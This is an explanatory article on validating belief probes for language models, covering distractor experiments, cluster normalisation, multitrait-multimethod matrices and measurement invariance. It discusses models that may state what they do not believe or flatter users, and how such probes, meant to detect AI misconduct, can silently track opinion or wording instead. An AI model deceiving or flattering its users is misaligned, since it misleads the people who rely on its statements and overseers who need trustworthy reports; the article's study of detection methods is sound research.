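So a disagreement between a probe and an answer has several possible causes. The probe may be following a distractor, the cut-off or answer format may be distorting the output, or the model may be saying something it doesn't believe. The model may also have no single belief on the matter, with different information reaching the probe and the output. A third measure can help to decide, but only if it doesn't share the weakness in question. A second probe fitted to the same contrast pairs would side with the first one's distractor.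 (Psychologists organise such comparisons in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which also includes measures of rival constructs.)

When a model rarely lies, most disagreements between its answers and even a very good probe can be the probe's mistakes. Suppose a model says what it doesn't believe on 10 questions out of 1,000, and a probe identifies its belief correctly 95% of the time. The probe will detect 9 or 10 of the lies, but it will also misread about 50 of the 990 honest answers, so about 50 of the roughly 59 disagreements will be the probe's mistakes.

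## Discriminant validity: telling belief from sentiment, opinion and wording

Two methods can agree because both track the same distractor. To find out whether they do, researchers need items for which belief and the distractor predict different results. Psychologists call the resulting evidence discriminant validity. An anxiety test whose scores mostly followed vocabulary would lack it, even if the scores also predicted sweaty palms well.

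Take sentiment as the rival. If the cheerful statements in a dataset are true 80% of the time and the gloomy ones false 80% of the time, a probe that tracks only cheerfulness is 80% accurate. Separating the two requires all four combinations, in equal numbers, as in these invented examples:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| True | Most people recover from colds | Smoking causes lung cancer |
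| False | Nobody has ever died in a war | Every ship ever built has sunk |

If half the true statements and half the false ones in a test set are pleasant, a probe that detects only cheerfulness is 50% accurate. A real probe may respond to both truth and pleasantness. Suppose its average scores are 0.9 for pleasant truths, 0.6 for unpleasant truths, 0.4 for pleasant falsehoods and 0.1 for unpleasant falsehoods. Truth then adds 0.5 to the score on average, and pleasantness adds 0.3. Accuracy could completely hide the effect of pleasantness, because a cut-off at 0.5 puts all four averages on the correct side.

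The design should also use items the model almost certainly gets right, because researchers control whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. The rival feature should carry no information about the answer. If an expert in the prompt endorses an answer, for example, a sensible reader becomes more confident in it, and a good belief probe's output should change too.

### Banana and Shed

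Farquhar and colleagues built crossed datasets for label-free probes, in which two features vary independently. In the simplest, each contrast pair contained the same IMDb film review twice, with one text ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. A probe that tracked the reviews' sentiment would detect the added words only at chance, and one that tracked the words would detect sentiment only at chance.

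They fitted three label-free methods to activations from Chinchilla: CCS, principal component analysis and k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups, here two. Each method had 50 random starts. All three did well on the original prompts. With the added words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Principal components and k-means separated Banana from Shed well, while the CCS runs divided, with a substantial number detecting the added word perfectly. A plot of the activations showed groups by word and, less clearly, by sentiment, so the model still represented what the review said. (A supervised probe also did well, but its accuracy comes from the data it was fitted to, which is weak evidence.)

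The effect varied with the task and the model. On DBpedia, a set of short texts to sort by topic, the right answer lay along Chinchilla's first principal component and the added word along the second. Principal component analysis and k-means stayed accurate, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. A T5 model trained to follow instructions was less affected, although some CCS runs on it still detected the word.

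Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same added word, so comparing them should cancel it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains how a contrast-pair method can still detect it. A model may represent the XOR of the answer word and the added word, which differs between the two texts. In the invented activations below, the first number is 3 for "positive" with Banana or "negative" with Shed, and −3 for the other two combinations. The second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false.

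| Review | Added word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (6, 2) |
| Unfavourable | Banana | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (6, −2) |
| Favourable | Shed | (−3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−6, 2) |
| Unfavourable | Shed | (−3, −1) | (3, 1) | (−6, −2) |

The "positive" texts and the "negative" texts each average (0, 0), so the usual centring changes nothing. The differences vary three times as much along the first number as along the second, so the principal-component method would sort the reviews into Banana and Shed. CCS could use either number, because both change sign between the two texts, which is the case the theorems about its loss describe.

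### A character's opinion

Because few real prompts end in "Banana", Farquhar and colleagues next tried a prompt closer to ordinary text. It introduced Alice, an expert on the sentiment of film reviews, and said that everyone copies her answers. After each review it stated that Alice thought the review positive or negative, chosen at random, and then asked "What do you think?" On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS runs agreed with one another. Most other combinations of model and dataset gave similar results, but for the instruction-trained T5 the researchers had to state Alice's view five times to get them.

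The probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer word, not a simulated character's belief. Describing Alice's view without the words "positive" or "negative", for example by saying she gave the film five stars, would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment also breaks the rule that the rival should carry no information. Alice was right half the time across the dataset, but the model processed each prompt separately, so it had no access to her record, only the statement that she was an expert. Some movement towards her view could therefore be a real change of belief, although it is hard to see why her opinion would outweigh a review that opens by calling the film an all-time favourite.

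In a third experiment, the model had to choose between two topics for a text from DBpedia, and the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion on that text. Worked examples at the start of the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was "company", which she avoided because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers chose each probe's orientation using only the non-company texts, so a probe that followed Alice would be scored as wrong about companies and right about everything else.

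Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did this, and they differed from the rest only in their random starting points. Principal components and k-means mostly gave the right topic, although a plot of the activations showed that the data also split by Alice's answers. On the original T5, CCS seemed mainly to distinguish companies from everything else, and its accuracy on the other topics was about 60%. On the instruction-trained T5, it was accurate on all topics.

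Word matching is a less likely explanation here, but the prompt is ambiguous in a different way. It ends with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. If Alice always avoids "company", the true sentence is the one that reports her wrong answer. A probe that measured whether the model believed the whole sentence should therefore track Alice's answer. The result is still a problem for anyone who wanted the probe to identify the topic of the text, because nothing in the method determines which proposition the score is about. But it is not clear evidence that the probe measures someone else's belief instead of the model's.

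The result also failed to replicate on smaller models. With Mistral-7B, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports that most ordinary CCS probes were accurate about companies and that none followed Alice. The model's own answers did change:

| Model | Answers correct on companies, Alice honest | Answers correct on companies, Alice avoiding the word |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
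| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

The Mistral result is good discriminant evidence for the probe, because CCS tracked the correct topic while the model's output moved towards the character's answer. Some of the drop in Mistral's accuracy may be confusion, since its accuracy on other topics also fell, from 98% to 62%. The researchers suspect that Chinchilla's result differs because of its size, since a model with ten times as many parameters may represent Alice's attitude more distinctly. If so, as models improve, label-free probes would get worse at tracking the correct answer rather than a character's opinion. But the two models differ in much besides size, so comparing them can't show whether size is the cause.

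### Plain statements and "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann fitted CCS to plain statements and their negations. About half the statements in each group were true, so negation and truth varied independently, as discriminant validity requires, without the researchers inserting a feature. CCS's accuracy stayed near chance in every setting they tried.

The probes for the last layer and the fourth layer from the end mostly detected "not". Scores from the second of these averaged 0.990 for plain statements and 0.012 for negated ones. Eight layers from the end, the averages were 0.389 for plain statements and 0.601 for negated ones, and accuracy was 50.2%. The loss there was also low, so most individual scores must have been close to 0 or 1. That means about two in five plain statements scored near 1 and the rest near 0, and nobody knows what distinguished the two groups. A crossed design can show that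 a probe tracks something other than truth, but it can identify what the probe tracks only if the researchers varied that property.

CCS doesn't fail on plain statements in general, since the strictly linear probes that Schouten and Bloem fitted were almost perfect on statements about cities. The two studies used different models, statements, layers and kinds of probe, and any of these might account for the gap. (Supervised probes have their own difficulties with negation.)

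### Rivals that occur naturally

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in February 2026, including CCS, principal components and several ways of prompting the model for answers. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B. The first set used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct. The researchers added a feature to one of the two solutions at random.

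| Added feature | What the researchers changed | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor in the prompt gives the same answer as the chosen solution | Falls by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The chosen solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stays within 5 points |
| Tense | The chosen solution is in the past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

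Canavan and colleagues think that the professor matters most because agreement with a person is more prominent in the model's activations than punctuation or grammar. This version is harder to explain by word matching than the one with Alice. The professor gives a number and the text ends in "True" or "False", so a probe following the professor would have to depend on which solution the number came from. But the objection about testimony is stronger here, because the methods gave the model no chance to work through the problem, and a reader who can't check the arithmetic has good reason to trust a professor. A valid belief probe may therefore lose some of the same accuracy.

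Testimony can't explain the results on the PolitiFact comments, where nearly every method agreed more closely with political leaning than with factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. An 8-billion-parameter model probably doesn't know whether many of these claims are true, so low accuracy alone would mean little. But the agreement with political leaning shows that the scores were not just noisy, and a user without labels could have mistaken a left–right scale for a truth scale.

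Canavan and colleagues did the same with comments from a news site, using prompts that asked whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. In this case the model could almost certainly tell the two apart. Yet when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the labels from almost every method matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, a method related to ICM that uses less compute.

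Toxicity is also a likely rival explanation in work that uses CCS to study a model's values. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* applies the method to pairs such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and treats the separation between them as a sign of what the model believes. A probe that tracked pleasantness or social acceptability would also separate them. One useful control in the study replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores worsened for some models but not others, which the researchers took as a sign that the affected models represent the opposition between harmful and safe claims. The control helps rule out a probe that responds to any extra word in that position, but it can't separate belief from offensiveness, because "not" changes both. Separating them would require a dataset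 that includes offensive-sounding truths and agreeable falsehoods.

### Missing answers and missing facts

Sometimes the fitting data contain only one kind of item, so the rival can't be separated from belief. Besides the imbalanced maths problems, Canavan and colleagues tried a more realistic case, in which each item was a sequence of ten computer commands, either harmless or part of an attempt to download and run malware. Anyone looking for such attacks would have mostly harmless examples for fitting a probe.

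When 99% or 100% of the fitting data were harmless, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. A supervised probe fitted only to simple statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.67 on the smaller one. Performance was poor even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to prominent features unrelated to truth, such as answer length, which nobody had deliberately inserted.

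On the mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, where a good probe would be less confident about the politics, Canavan and colleagues measured

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

where the mixture contains equal shares of each kind. The denominator includes the gap between the two averages:

variance of all the scores = ½ × maths variance + ½ × politics variance + ¼ × (difference between the averages)²

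If the maths scores and the political scores each have a variance of 1 and the same average, relative confidence is 50%. If their averages differ by 2, it falls to 25%. CCS resembled the second case, because its scores depended mostly on a distractor, namely whether an item was about maths or politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well, but it treated value judgements as facts and classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

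A model might have firm political views, and extreme scores on political items would then not be errors. Either way, a user who read "correct" as "the model takes this to be a fact" would be misled.

### Cluster normalisation

The most developed remedy for distractors is cluster normalisation, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. It changes the centring step but not the probe. The method first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. This average keeps what the two texts share, such as an added word, and cancels what reverses between them, including whether the text is true. The method then clusters the pairs by their averages, and centres and rescales the activations within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset.

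In the Banana example, the pairs form one group for each word. The two "positive" texts with Banana have an average of (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The same happens with Shed. The subtraction removes the combination of answer word and added word, leaving only truth for the probe to find.

On Mistral-7B, using random words and Alice's stated opinion as distractors, the method helped CCS considerably:

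| Probe | Random words: ordinary centring | Random words: by cluster | Alice's opinion: ordinary centring | Alice's opinion: by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Supervised | 94% | – | 85% | – |

Results were similar for most of the other five models, though cluster normalisation made the probes on Phi-2 worse in the experiment with Alice's opinion. That experiment also shows why researchers should measure agreement with the rival as well as accuracy. Most ordinary CCS probes on Mistral were near chance on the reviews, but only a few followed Alice, so something else must have caused most of the errors.

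Cluster normalisation removes features that the two texts of a pair share, along with those features' combinations with the answer word. It can't distinguish belief from popular opinion. If one text agrees with the answer the model accepts, the other disagrees with it, and the same is true of the answer most people would give. Both features therefore cancel in the pair's average, so the clusters can't depend on either, and centring by cluster leaves both in place.

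The model might also represent a verdict in a form that both texts share, such as "the right answer is yes". Clustering could find and remove other people's opinions if the model represented them this way, but it could instead remove the model's own verdict if that was represented this way. For instance, suppose we group the example by whether the review is favourable. The "positive" texts for favourable reviews are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), which average (0, 1). Subtracting this average leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which contain only the difference between Banana and Shed. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on the averages containing no information about knowledge, and reports that this seems to hold in practice.

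The paper also does not claim to address the difference between a model's own knowledge and a simulated person's. In one test, the prompt asked the model to judge claims designed to trick it, either directly or as the careful Professor Smith. The principal-component probe was 66% accurate with the direct prompt and 79% with the professor prompt, and cluster normalisation changed neither figure. It changed the accuracy of CCS by no more than one percentage point.

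Canavan and colleagues tried the method on the maths problems with the professor and found that it did not appreciably improve CCS or principal components. This may be because the professor's answer was a different number in each problem. Prompts in which the professor agrees with the first solution may therefore not form an obvious cluster, unlike the thousands of prompts that contain "Banana".

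### Using many directions

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many directions would work better when the most prominent one was wrong. They took 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the leading principal components, and combined their scores in two ways. The first method, which uses no labels, adds the directions one at a time, first reversing any that disagrees with the combination so far on more than half the items. It doesn't help when most of the directions lean towards the same distractor, because it then aligns the rest with that majority.

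The second method weights each direction by how well it ranks the easy, labelled statements about numbers. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on those statements counts about 55 times as much as one with 0.5. The method is no longer label-free, although it needs labels only for questions anyone can answer.

Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that avoided following political leaning on the PolitiFact comments, but they did not solve the problem with toxicity. The researchers also tried adding a supervised loss on the easy statements to the CCS loss, and concluded that neither this nor the ensembles were reliable. Labels on easy questions can exclude a distractor only if following it would produce wrong answers to those questions, and asking which of two numbers is larger hardly tests whether a probe follows political leaning.

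### Are the distractors too artificial?

The objection that these experiments set the probes up to fail is partly fair, especially for Banana and Shed. Farquhar and colleagues read the activation of the last token, which in the modified prompts belonged to the added word, so we would expect that word to be prominent there. They also fitted new probes to the modified prompts. The experiment therefore shows what the fitting procedure finds when a strong distractor is present, but not whether adding "Banana" would change the output of a probe fitted to clean prompts. Such a probe might still be acceptable even if fitting one to the modified prompts fails.

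Researchers insert distractors because they know where to look for them afterwards, but distractors also occur naturally. Examples include "not" in plain statements, political leaning in fact-checked claims, toxicity in news comments, answer length in computer commands, and sentiment in Schouten and Bloem's questions about causes and effects. Nobody has measured how often such a feature is more prominent than the right answer in ordinary data. The good results on unmodified film reviews don't help much here, because the right answer in those reviews is the sentiment of the text.

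The artificial prompts also resemble the cases where people most want a belief probe. When a model flatters its user, the user's opinion is in its prompt, much as Alice's was in Chinchilla's. In the experiments, researchers could use labels to tell that the probes had failed. Canavan and colleagues warn that someone looking for AI misconduct that people can't recognise would have no labels, and might not discover the failure until it had done serious harm.

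## A multitrait-multimethod matrix for a belief probe

If a probe's scores correlate 0.45 with a behavioural measure of belief, that is some evidence that the probe measures belief. The evidence is weaker if the scores correlate almost as highly with measures of common opinion or text likelihood. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed putting both kinds of correlation in one table. Researchers measure each of several attributes, or traits, by several methods, then correlate every measure with every other.

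They need more than one trait and more than one method because a score reflects both. In teacher ratings that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike discussed in 1920, ratings of intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of voice quality. The raters had probably let one general impression influence both ratings, but the two qualities might also be correlated in reality, and we can't tell from the ratings alone.

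A 1934 study shows how much a second method can reveal. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test covered the same four traits. The ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, while the rating and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. These four traits were the best of the eight studied.

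Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits within one method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use.

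The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second criterion, even though it may seem too obvious to state.

### Three traits and two methods

For a belief probe, the traits could be the model's belief, common opinion as the model represents it, and text likelihood. Researchers would fit CCS three times on the same 400 statements, once with contrast pairs about whether each statement is true, once with pairs about whether most people would agree with it, and once with pairs about whether its wording is ordinary.

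Each behavioural measure would come from a task that depends on the trait being measured. For belief, the model makes decisions that turn out well only if the statement is true. For opinion, it plays a game it wins by guessing the majority's answer. For likelihood, it picks the sentences a newspaper is most likely to have printed.

The correlations below are invented. Bold marks the same trait across methods.

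| | Probe: belief | Probe: opinion | Probe: likelihood | Behaviour: belief | Behaviour: opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: opinion | 0.65 | | | | |
| Probe: likelihood | 0.60 | 0.62 | | | |
| Behaviour: belief | **0.45** | 0.40 | 0.37 | | |
| Behaviour: opinion | 0.41 | **0.50** | 0.39 | 0.40 | |
| Behaviour: likelihood | 0.36 | 0.38 | **0.55** | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The signs of these correlations depend on which end of each probe the researchers treat as "true". They should make that choice using separate statements, because choosing whichever end agrees with behaviour would guarantee a positive correlation.

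### Reading the matrix

Belief passes the first criterion. With 400 independent statements, the 95% confidence interval around 0.45 runs from about 0.37 to 0.52.

The belief probe narrowly passes the second test, correlating 0.45 with behaviour that depends on belief and 0.41 with behaviour that depends on opinion. The gap of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.05, so it could easily be due to chance. A gap this size would need about 2,200 statements to reach the usual threshold of significance.

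Belief clearly fails the third criterion within the probes. The belief probe correlates 0.65 with the opinion probe, and this time the correlation exceeds belief's validity coefficient by more than four standard errors. All three probes may have picked up much the same prominent feature regardless of the question in the prompt, as happened with the PolitiFact comments.

Correcting for noise in the behavioural measures would not let belief pass both comparisons. Such noise would lower the 0.45 without affecting the correlations between probes. If the probes had a reliability of 0.9, belief would pass the comparison with those correlations, after correction for attenuation, only if the behavioural measures had a reliability of about 0.43 or less. But at 0.43, the same correction would raise the correlation between belief and opinion within behaviour from 0.40 to about 0.93, and belief would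 fail the comparison with that correlation.

The fourth criterion looks better. Belief and opinion always have the highest correlation of any two traits, and belief and likelihood the lowest. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of this consistency, the correlation between one method's list of trait correlations and the other's. The index is 1.0 here, but each list has only three numbers, which would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. Campbell and Fiske calculated a similar figure for 22 personality traits, which give 231 correlations per method, and got 0.84.

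Different traits correlate 0.62 on average within the probes and 0.385 across methods, so sharing the probing method adds about 0.24 to the correlation. Sharing belief adds only 0.065, because belief correlates 0.45 with itself across methods and the four other cross-method correlations that involve belief average 0.385. If the measures are about equally reliable, the probing method therefore contributes more variance than belief does.

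A more convincing matrix might look like this:

| Correlations | Example above | More convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.24 |
| Different traits within probes | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.28 to 0.34 |
| Different traits within behaviour | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.30 |

The correlations between traits don't have to be zero, because models and people agree about many things. We shouldn't expect a perfect matrix either, since even the best data Campbell and Fiske could find, ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, didn't produce one. Assertiveness correlated 0.71 between the staff's ratings and the teammates', but only 0.46 between the teammates' ratings and the trainees' own. Self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more, at 0.48, with the teammates' ratings of talkativeness.

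### Splitting a score into trait and method

Psychologists later tried to estimate the trait and method parts of each score directly. Their factor models treat a score as a sum:

score = a × trait + c × method + error

The belief factor contributes to both belief scores, and the probing factor contributes to all three probe scores. If every factor has a variance of 1 and trait factors are unrelated to method factors, the model implies the following correlations:

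- Same trait, different methods: a² + c₁c₂ × (correlation between methods)
- Different traits, same method: a² × (correlation between traits) + c²
- Different traits, different methods: a² × (correlation between traits) + c₁c₂ × (correlation between methods)

The trouble is that very different values can fit the same matrix. Suppose a is equal for every score. These two solutions both reproduce the averages in the example to within about 0.01:

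| | Only traits correlate | Only methods correlate |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between traits | 0.77 | 0 |
| Correlation between methods | 0 | 0.80 |
| Trait share of a probe score's variance | 50% | 12% |
| Method share of a probe score's variance | 24% | 62% |

In the first solution, belief, opinion and likelihood overlap heavily. In the second they are unrelated, and something both methods share, such as the model's familiarity with the subject, raises or lowers all the scores together. Campbell and Fiske discuss a real case of this ambiguity, in which a test used verbal and pictorial questions to measure mechanical and electrical knowledge. One analysis attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, which could have been practical experience or skill at multiple-choice tests.

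Letting a vary between scores makes things worse. With three traits and two methods, there are then 22 unknowns but only 21 variances and correlations, so there is no unique solution. A third method, such as asking the language model directly, would give 45 variances and correlations for 33 unknowns.

Marsh and colleagues explain that even when there are enough data in principle, the software often finds no solution or returns impossible ones, such as negative variances. This happens even with simulated data built to suit the model. Researchers can stabilise the model by assuming that the methods are uncorrelated, dropping one method factor, or replacing the method factors with correlated errors. But each choice restricts what researchers can learn about methods from the model, and experts don't agree on which is best. In the example, assuming uncorrelated methods would impose the first solution.

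Marsh and colleagues instead go back to the original criteria and improve the correlations. They use several indicators for each combination of trait and method, estimate the correlations without measurement error, and test the criteria statistically. For a belief probe, the indicators could be probes fitted to differently worded prompts. This seems the better option for now, because the criteria depend mostly on differences between correlations, and in both solutions above, sharing a trait adds about 0.115 on average.

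### Which statements, and how many

The statements have to include cases where the traits come apart. "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is false but popular and familiar, while "Bats can see" is true and widely doubted. Combining true or false, popular or unpopular, and ordinary or odd wording gives eight kinds of statement. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) offers some hope that such features separate often enough. Across the wrong answers in four question sets, the Wikipedia popularity of an answer correlated only about 0.2 with its plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o. (Popularity on Wikipedia is not the same as common opinion, though.)

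Using equal numbers of all eight kinds of statement would make the traits nearly unrelated, provided that the model believes the true statements and rejects the false ones. Good measures of different traits should then have correlations near zero. The same measures would be more strongly correlated on ordinary text, where true, popular and familiar statements overlap. The matrix therefore describes the probe only on the mix of statements tested.

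The range of each trait also affects its correlations. If the model knew every fact in the set perfectly, belief would vary little, while likelihood could still vary widely. The narrow range would then lower belief's correlation across methods, whatever the quality of its probe.

Adding statements is easier than adding models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlated scores on two personality questionnaires across 25 models. The largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

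Models also differ in general ability, which can affect every measure at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that factor models of benchmark scores tend to recover the language model's size instead of a distinct capability. Checkpoints from a single training run would probably have the same problem, since later ones are usually better at most things and neighbouring ones are nearly the same model.

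### Can behaviour serve as the second method?

The matrix uses behaviour as an independent measure of belief, but behaviour also needs validating. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that models' direct reports only partly recovered what drove their choices. Exact agreement across prompt variants and repeated samples was uncommon.

Combining many decisions can help. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for 3 probability judgements and 13 decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then inferred a single hidden degree of belief for each case. For highly capable models, beliefs inferred from the judgements predicted the decisions well, and beliefs inferred from the decisions predicted the judgements well, with concordance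 (a generalisation of AUROC) between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

This is good evidence that one number can summarise a capable model's behaviour on a case. But Smolin and Wilder did not measure a rival trait, so the number might reflect what the model expects an informed person to think. A matrix would test this by including tasks about opinion.

Their results also bear on when to read the activations. In the two models they tested, about half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case came from differences in the reasoning it wrote first. A probe reading taken before the reasoning could therefore differ from a later decision because the reasoning changed the model's answer. Researchers should take both measures from the same run, after the same reasoning.

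*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) suggests another check, designed for the probabilities that models state but applicable to any way of eliciting belief. If a model's actions still predict the truth among cases with the same elicited probability, the model must be using information that this probability doesn't capture. The same test could show that a probe captures only part of what guides the model's decisions, but it requires knowing the right answers.

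Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for complete disagreement between two measures, such as a probe and the model's behaviour. Both measures may be bad, one may measure something other than the trait, or the trait may not be a single thing, as when a model has no single belief on the matter.

### The nearest published work

No one seems to have published a matrix of this kind for probes. Campbell and Fiske complained in 1959 that most studies reported only part of a matrix, either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one. The probing literature is similarly incomplete.

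*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides part of such a matrix, for one trait. A supervised truth probe's scores correlated 0.21 on average with whether a model playing a historical character defended a statement when challenged. The statements were all false claims that the character would have accepted, and this narrow range may have lowered the correlation.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) has 1,036 traits but only one method. It builds a direction for each concept from stories illustrating its two poles, which amounts to using labels. In one model, the direction for warmth had a cosine of 0.94 with the direction for empathy (1 would mean identical directions), against a median of 0.16 with the other concepts. Warmth and empathy are similar concepts, but without a second method we can't tell how much of the 0.94 comes from the stories. *Tracing Psychometric Inference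 in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to meeting the fourth criterion by comparing the cosines between trait directions with correlations between the same traits in people.

Complete matrices do exist for tests that involve language models, and their correlations can depend heavily on the analysis. *EviDial* (2026) used five protocols to judge whether nine symptoms of depression could be assessed. Judgments of the same symptom correlated 0.74 on average across protocols, and judgments of different symptoms correlated 0.31 within a protocol. After each participant's average was subtracted, these correlations fell to 0.62 and −0.07. Researchers could subtract each statement's average in a probe matrix to see how much of the overlap between traits comes from statements that score high on everything. The subtraction would also artificially lower the correlations between traits, so researchers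 should report results with and without it.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored online posts for psychological traits with two text-analysis tools. The tools' trait profiles for the same post had an average correlation of 0.71, but their scores for the same trait correlated only 0.06 across posts. The paper attributes this to calibration, but differences in scale or starting point don't change a correlation. The tools may have given most posts a similar profile. A probe and a behavioural measure could likewise both score most statements higher on belief than on likelihood, yet disagree about which statements the model believes.

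The best discriminant evidence on probes themselves comes from *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026). Klein trained supervised probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using data in which opinions of the food and the service matched 90% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, several probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC. Yet changing only the opinion of the food in a review moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the average score gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe. Changing the opinion of the service moved all of their scores by roughly the full gap, so testing only whether the probes responded to service would not have revealed that they also responded to food.

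When food and service were unrelated in the training data, the average shift among the near-best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. A label-free probe has no labels to tie it to the service, so it could track only the food. Balancing its fitting data would help, but the researchers would have to know which reviews praised the service. For a belief probe, they would have to know which statements the model believes.

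## Measurement invariance across wording, negation and subject matter

To use a belief probe on new material, we have to assume that its scores mean the same thing there as they did on the material used to fit it. If a model is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in Italy, a good probe should give both statements similar scores. Psychologists need a similar assumption, which they call measurement invariance, whenever they compare depression scores between men and women or between countries.

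### Equal beliefs, equal scores

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI systems, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993. A score X is invariant with respect to a group g if, for every level y of the construct ξ,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores. In other words, once we know how strongly the model believes a statement, learning which group the statement belongs to should not change our prediction of its score. In psychology the groups consist of people. For a probe they are contexts, such as prompt templates, plain and negated sentences, topics or languages.

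Most tests of invariance assume that the score depends on the construct in a straight line:

score = intercept + loading × belief + error

The loading is how much the score rises when belief rises by one unit, and the intercept is the average score when belief is zero. In the invented example below, belief is +1 for a statement the model accepts and −1 for one it rejects, and the scores have no measurement error.

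| Context | Intercept | Loading | Score if accepted | Score if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| French | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal wording | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Negated sentences | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The same belief gets a different score in each context. The probe is half as sensitive in French as in plain English. It is as sensitive in legal wording as in plain English, but a cut-off at 0 would classify every legally worded statement as true. The loading for negated sentences is negative, so the probe ranks them backwards, which would give an AUROC near 0.

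Psychologists test for invariance in steps. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes the three usual levels, and *Comparisons of the Factor Structure and Measurement Invariance* adds a fourth, often called strict invariance.

| Level | What has to be equal | What it allows for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The construct behind the scores | Using the probe separately in each context |
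| Metric | Also the loading | Comparing how far apart two beliefs are |
| Scalar | Also the intercept | Using one cut-off, and comparing averages between contexts |
| Strict | Also the spread of the errors | Expecting the same error rate everywhere |

If even the configural level fails, scores from different contexts can't be compared at all. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* gives two possible reasons: the groups may differ in the construct being measured, or in which items measure it. Meredith's definition covers the whole distribution of scores, so it requires the strict level.

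Most probing papers report a separate AUROC for each dataset, which can't reveal a difference in intercepts. Suppose the errors in the example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92 within each wording, plain English or legal. It falls to 0.87 when we pool the two in equal numbers, because many false statements in legal wording score higher than true ones in plain English.

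A probe also gives each statement only one score, whereas psychologists usually test invariance on questionnaires with several items. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, explains that with a single item, four quantities might differ between groups (the loading, the spread of the errors, and the average and spread of the construct), but the data supply only an average and a spread. When Indonesians give high answers to a survey question about happiness, they may be happier, or they may tend to give higher answers at the same level of happiness. Likewise, if a probe's scores are lower in French, the model may accept fewer of the French statements or the intercept may be lower.

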